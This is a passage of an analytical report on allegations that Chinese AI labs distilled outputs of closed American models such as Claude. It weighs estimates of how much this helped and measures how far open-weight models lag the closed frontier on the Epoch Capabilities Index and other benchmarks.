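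In July Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build its new model, Kimi K3 (The News International, 2026, *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable to build Kimi*). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3. Even if he is right, Moonshot could still have used earlier Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

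Three US security agencies made the strongest accusation in an advisory of 8 September, which named six Chinese companies and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, according to CyberScoop. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies dated DeepSeek's activity to at least late 2024, before R1's release.

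In April, China's embassy in Washington dismissed the White House's accusations as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. But at a private meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to a US official quoted in the Reuters review that AsiaOne published. They made no concrete commitments.

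The Reuters review, from November, is valuable because it relies on Chinese documents rather than the accusers' logs. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 o1 answers into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. In another from April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. The documents leave little doubt that the practice is common and often quite open. But most of the examples involve small or specialised models, so they don't show how much the leading Chinese models gained.

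### How much the answers were worth

In Interconnects, Lambert estimated how many tokens the February figures represent. Moonshot and MiniMax together account for 16.4 million exchanges. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, the total would be 164 to 410 billion tokens, which Lambert gives as 150 to 400 billion. Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset held 20 billion, and Lambert considers ten times that reasonable. Moonshot and MiniMax could therefore have collected enough to improve their models meaningfully.

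On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to only 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, and Lambert expects them to have a negligible effect on its next model. Even if every exchange had been a request to grade an answer, they would have covered less than 1 per cent of a run of 20 million attempts. The cold-start result is a reason for some caution, since a few thousand traces can matter greatly to a model that has none, but by 2026 DeepSeek had had its own reasoning models for a year.

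Lambert made this estimate before the disclosure about Alibaba. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would contain roughly 290 to 720 billion tokens. All these totals depend on a guess about the length of an exchange, and a developer would discard some of the data it collected.

Anthropic says Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on this kind of extraction. Lambert does not think it is crucial, and estimates the benefit at perhaps a few months in a particular domain where the American companies are well ahead. Anthropic can count requests but cannot see what the other companies did with the answers, and it has a commercial and political interest in the matter. Lambert knows from experience how hard it is to use a teacher model's answers to train a better student model, but he has no access to the Chinese companies' data and is a committed advocate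 of open models.

On the public evidence, Lambert's estimate is more plausible for general ability, mainly because R1-Zero got so far without example traces. Anthropic's case is strongest for coding and tool use, where three of the four companies concentrated their requests and Claude was ahead. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same base model twice, once with a closed model's answers and once with an open model's, and keep everything else the same. Florian Brand, who follows open models with Lambert, doubts that any lab will publish such a comparison, because the lab would have to reveal how it obtained the closed model's reasoning.

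## How large the gap is, and what could hold it there

Without such an experiment, the best evidence is indirect: how long open models take to catch up, and whether that time changes when conditions change. Researchers have measured the lag in several ways, with results ranging from about one month to 14 months.

### How to measure a lag

Much of this work comes from Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Plotting the best closed and best open scores at each date gives two rising lines. The vertical distance between the lines is the gap in points, and the horizontal distance is the lag in months.

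Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot, shows how the lag is calculated. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. The best closed score had stayed at about 150 from August 2025 until 18 November, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5. The lag is five months, counted from 17 November, the last day no closed model was ahead of K2.6's score. It then grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. Even when open developers keep pace, the lag rises between releases and falls when a better open model comes out, so the published figures are usually averages.

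The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives K2.6 a range of 148 to 159. Its main estimate of the lag counts an open model as caught up once it statistically ties the closed one, meaning that it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of resamples of the benchmark results. The average lag from January to May 2026 was four months under this rule and six months under a stricter one that requires the open model's score to be higher outright.

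These figures give the age of the closed model that the best open model now matches, not how long open developers will take to match today's best closed model.

### The estimates

*How far behind are open models?* (2026), by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, measures the gap without a combined score. It sets thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later. About 110 such data points gave a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot download.

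Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in June 2026. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate for the next version, GLM-5.3.

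| Comparison | Period or date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, ECI (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 |
| Open and closed models, ECI, ties count (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| The same, higher score required (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 6 |
| Chinese and US models, ECI (Epoch AI) | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open and closed models, public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
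| Open and closed models, private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| Open and closed models, hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 |
| Open and closed models, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread comes from the choice of benchmark. Open models do relatively worse on private tests, and both Epoch AI and the WeirdML team suspect that open-model developers train harder for the public ones. The WeirdML team expects the gap on real work to be larger still, since the big closed companies have more paying customers to learn from. But some errors exaggerate the gap on private tests. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can be slightly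 faulty. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a private benchmark, which may have raised its models' scores.

The estimates also disagree about the trend. The WeirdML team found that the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI found that the gap in hacking has instead shrunk, after open models trailed by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's two averages, 3.5 and 4 months, are too close to show a change, given that the 90 per cent interval for the earlier one runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI also changed its method between the two.

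Over a longer period, the lag has not been constant. In May 2024, DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. In July, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Epoch AI rates as statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model and a month old. This cut the lag from 14 months to about one month. Open models held that position until September, when OpenAI released o1-mini and the lag grew again.

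Open and closed models may have nearly tied again in July 2026, depending on how far one trusts the benchmarks. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol, 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and 49 days after Claude Opus 4.8. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), scaling01 writes that K3's results, taken at face value, suggest it had caught up with these models, but disputes that reading.

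### Open models, Chinese models and unreleased models

The gap between open and closed models is different from the gap between Chinese and American ones, though people often use them interchangeably because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. Llama 3.1, an open American model, closed the first gap but did not narrow the second. This is one reason the Chinese lag averages seven months and the open lag 3.5, although a stricter rule for ties also contributes. When the WeirdML team repeated their analysis with only Chinese open models, the results barely changed from July 2024 onwards, but the lag before then was notably longer.

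The Chinese company Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024, but this has not put them clearly ahead of open models. Its closed Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scored 144.9 on the ECI, while an open Qwen model from July scored 145.8. In the United States, OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, two days before GPT-5. The open model scored 140.8, nine points lower than GPT-5. OpenAI almost certainly had access to its own models' outputs, but it chose to release a much smaller model, which Epoch AI estimates took less than a tenth of the computing power. Some of the open–closed gap therefore depends on what companies choose to release.

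Another part of the gap goes unmeasured because Epoch AI can score only models with enough public benchmark results, and closed companies sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons. The lag can also differ greatly depending on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. The first Chinese model to pass it was Kimi K2.5, in January 2026. That is nine months after the release but 13 after the announcement, although the version OpenAI released may not have been quite the one it announced.

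### Months and points

The gap in points can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Taken at face value, Epoch AI's figures of 8 points and four months imply that the frontier gains 2 points a month. If that rate doubled and open models stayed four months behind, the gap would grow to 16 points.

The real frontier has moved more slowly than this. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, but OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart, which is roughly 1 point a month. "Four months behind" is therefore a generous description of an 8-point gap. The month and point figures are inconsistent because Epoch AI counts ties as catching up when it measures the gap in months, but uses the plain difference in scores when it measures the gap in points.

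Measuring the gap in months can also obscure how far ahead the best closed model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. By then, Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

### Imitation or computing power

If imitation sets the lag, the lag is the time a developer needs to query a new closed model, filter the answers, train on them and release the result. Querying can start quickly. MiniMax, for example, switched to a new Claude within a day. Training takes longer. In Epoch AI's April 2026 essay, Anson Ho uses three months as a rough figure for a new training run. The whole process could easily take about four months, and would take about the same time for each new closed model.

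Ho attributes the gap to computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A laboratory with a tenth of the computing power could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying those of frontier laboratories, or training on the outputs of frontier models. Ho doubts that the first two help poorer laboratories much more than richer ones. Richer laboratories can run more experiments and pay researchers more, and they can copy published methods as easily as anyone else.

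Training on a stronger model's outputs favours developers with fewer resources. Ho estimates that it cuts the computing power needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. Qwen models distilled from R1 matched ordinary models' scores on a science benchmark with several times less initial training, and on a mathematics benchmark with at least hundreds of times less. A difference this large suggests that a single benchmark is a poor guide to the overall saving.

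Ho therefore looks for gains across many subjects at once, and the main example is Lambert's Olmo 3. It beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of the recipe, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on what it contributed there. Counting only training tokens overstates the gain, because it leaves out the computing power that the teacher used to write its answers. However, the models that Olmo 3 beat may also have learned from teachers, which would make the comparison understate the benefit.

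Ho adds several caveats. Distillation works less well as the student gets smaller, and distilled models may be better at benchmarks than at other work. Companies that build closed models can keep the best ones to themselves. Developers also still have to do their own reinforcement learning, as Lambert argues too.

A simple calculation shows why a steady lag is compatible with either explanation. Call a laboratory's computing power, multiplied by how efficiently it uses it, its effective computing power. Suppose this grows by a factor g every year at both a closed and an open laboratory, and the open one always has r times less. If capability depends only on effective computing power, then

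lag in years = log r / log g

If g is 10, for example, a tenfold disadvantage means a lag of 12 months. If distillation saves a factor of three, the remaining disadvantage is 3.3-fold and the lag is about six months. If it saves a factor of five, the lag is less than four months. In each case the lag stays constant as long as the ratio, the growth rate and the saving do. A lag of about four months could therefore come from a tenfold disadvantage with a fivefold saving from distillation, a twofold disadvantage with no saving, or a copying routine that takes four months.

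The exceptions are more informative than the average. Epoch AI estimates that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, compared with a speculative 2.7 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap therefore closed when an open developer had as much computing power as the frontier, as Ho's explanation predicts. R1 is harder to explain this way because it came close to o1 within months on roughly a tenth of the computing power, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Ho replies that the shift to reasoning models gave an unusually large boost in efficiency while every laboratory was still learning how to make that shift.

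The weakest point in Ho's case is the claim that the compute gap has been stable. The gap in training runs has grown somewhat, and nobody has good data on the laboratories' total budgets, so Ho only weakly guesses that the overall gap has been stable. The two explanations also overlap. Interconnects calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute", because a developer who cannot buy chips can still pay for a closed model's answers. The Reuters review published by AsiaOne also describes the use of American models' outputs as partly China's response to tighter chip controls.

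It would be easier to separate the two factors if one changed while the other stayed the same, but that looks unlikely. Ho expected American spending on data centres to widen the compute gap in the next few years, and quoted Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, under pressure from both export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If that happens, the lag alone won't show whether the export controls or the crackdown was responsible.

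### If access to closed models ended

Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that Chinese laboratories would lose little if they could no longer use American models. Like Lambert, Millidge thinks distilled answers mostly help a model get started, and cites R1-Zero as evidence that even this help is not essential. A laboratory without a teacher model could have its own model answer each question many times and train it on the best answers. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write worked solutions, as American companies do through contractors such as Scale and Surge. Millidge suspects they use other models because doing so is far cheaper.

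This is a convincing argument that progress would continue, but a less convincing one that it would hardly slow. Millidge concedes that generating answers without a teacher wastes some computing power, which is Chinese laboratories' scarcest resource, and that working with human experts is slow and expensive. Zyphra distils other companies' models too, so Millidge knows the practice at first hand but also has a reason to defend it.

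tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, are more worried. They want American companies to be able to slow down for the sake of safety, and ask how the gap would change if they did. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, based on domestic chips, talent and data, and ones derived from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage and the use of American models in research. Distillation deserves particular attention, they argue, because its influence is "plausibly significant" and it is relatively easy to fix.

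The average lag doesn't show whether open models advance mainly by copying or mainly through their own computing power and research. The difference would matter if progress at the frontier paused, because models that depend on copying would soon have little new to copy, while the others would keep improving and could overtake. Millidge says the hard part of reinforcement learning is building varied tasks that a model cannot cheat on, and treats this as the laboratories' own work. But tilmanr and Schaeffer count training tasks bought from American suppliers among the advantages that China gets from the United States.

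Lambert writes in Interconnects that stopping distillation completely seems almost impossible while closed companies sell access to their models, and that no leading company is likely to give up its API soon. He says limiting chip sales would have far more effect. The practical question is therefore what happens when access becomes slower, more expensive or limited to older models.

### Models that outsiders could not query

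Closed companies have already withheld some models, which allows a partial test of whether open developers need to distill from closed models. If they do, they should take longer to match a withheld model than one they can query. According to Interconnected, a newsletter separate from Lambert's Interconnects, many people predicted that delayed or limited releases of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models would nearly end large-scale distillation.

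Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2 had not matched either model by June, though catching up in two months would have been very fast. The US government's evaluator, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 less capable at hacking than Claude Opus 4.8, a publicly available model. AISI warns that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the April jumps.

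There is so far no good evidence that open developers have matched withheld models more slowly than released ones. Epoch AI's October result comes closer to a test but does not settle the question. It puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier from six to seven months earlier. Counted back from publication, that is between mid-March and mid-April, around when Mythos Preview appeared. Even if GLM-5.3 fell short of Mythos Preview, that model was only about six months old, so open developers were not yet later than usual.

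GPT-5.5 is a useful comparison because it made a similar jump in the same month and customers could query it. If open models match GPT-5.5 well before Mythos Preview, that would suggest access matters, though Mythos Preview may simply be harder to match. If they match both at about the same time, that would not show that access is unimportant, because developers could have distilled the relevant skills from GPT-5.5 or a later public Claude.

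The older case of o1 has a similar problem. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, yet DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview on several benchmarks 4.3 months after its release, close to the shortest lag in the WeirdML team's data. Either hiding the traces made little difference, or DeepSeek obtained them anyway, as OpenAI alleges.
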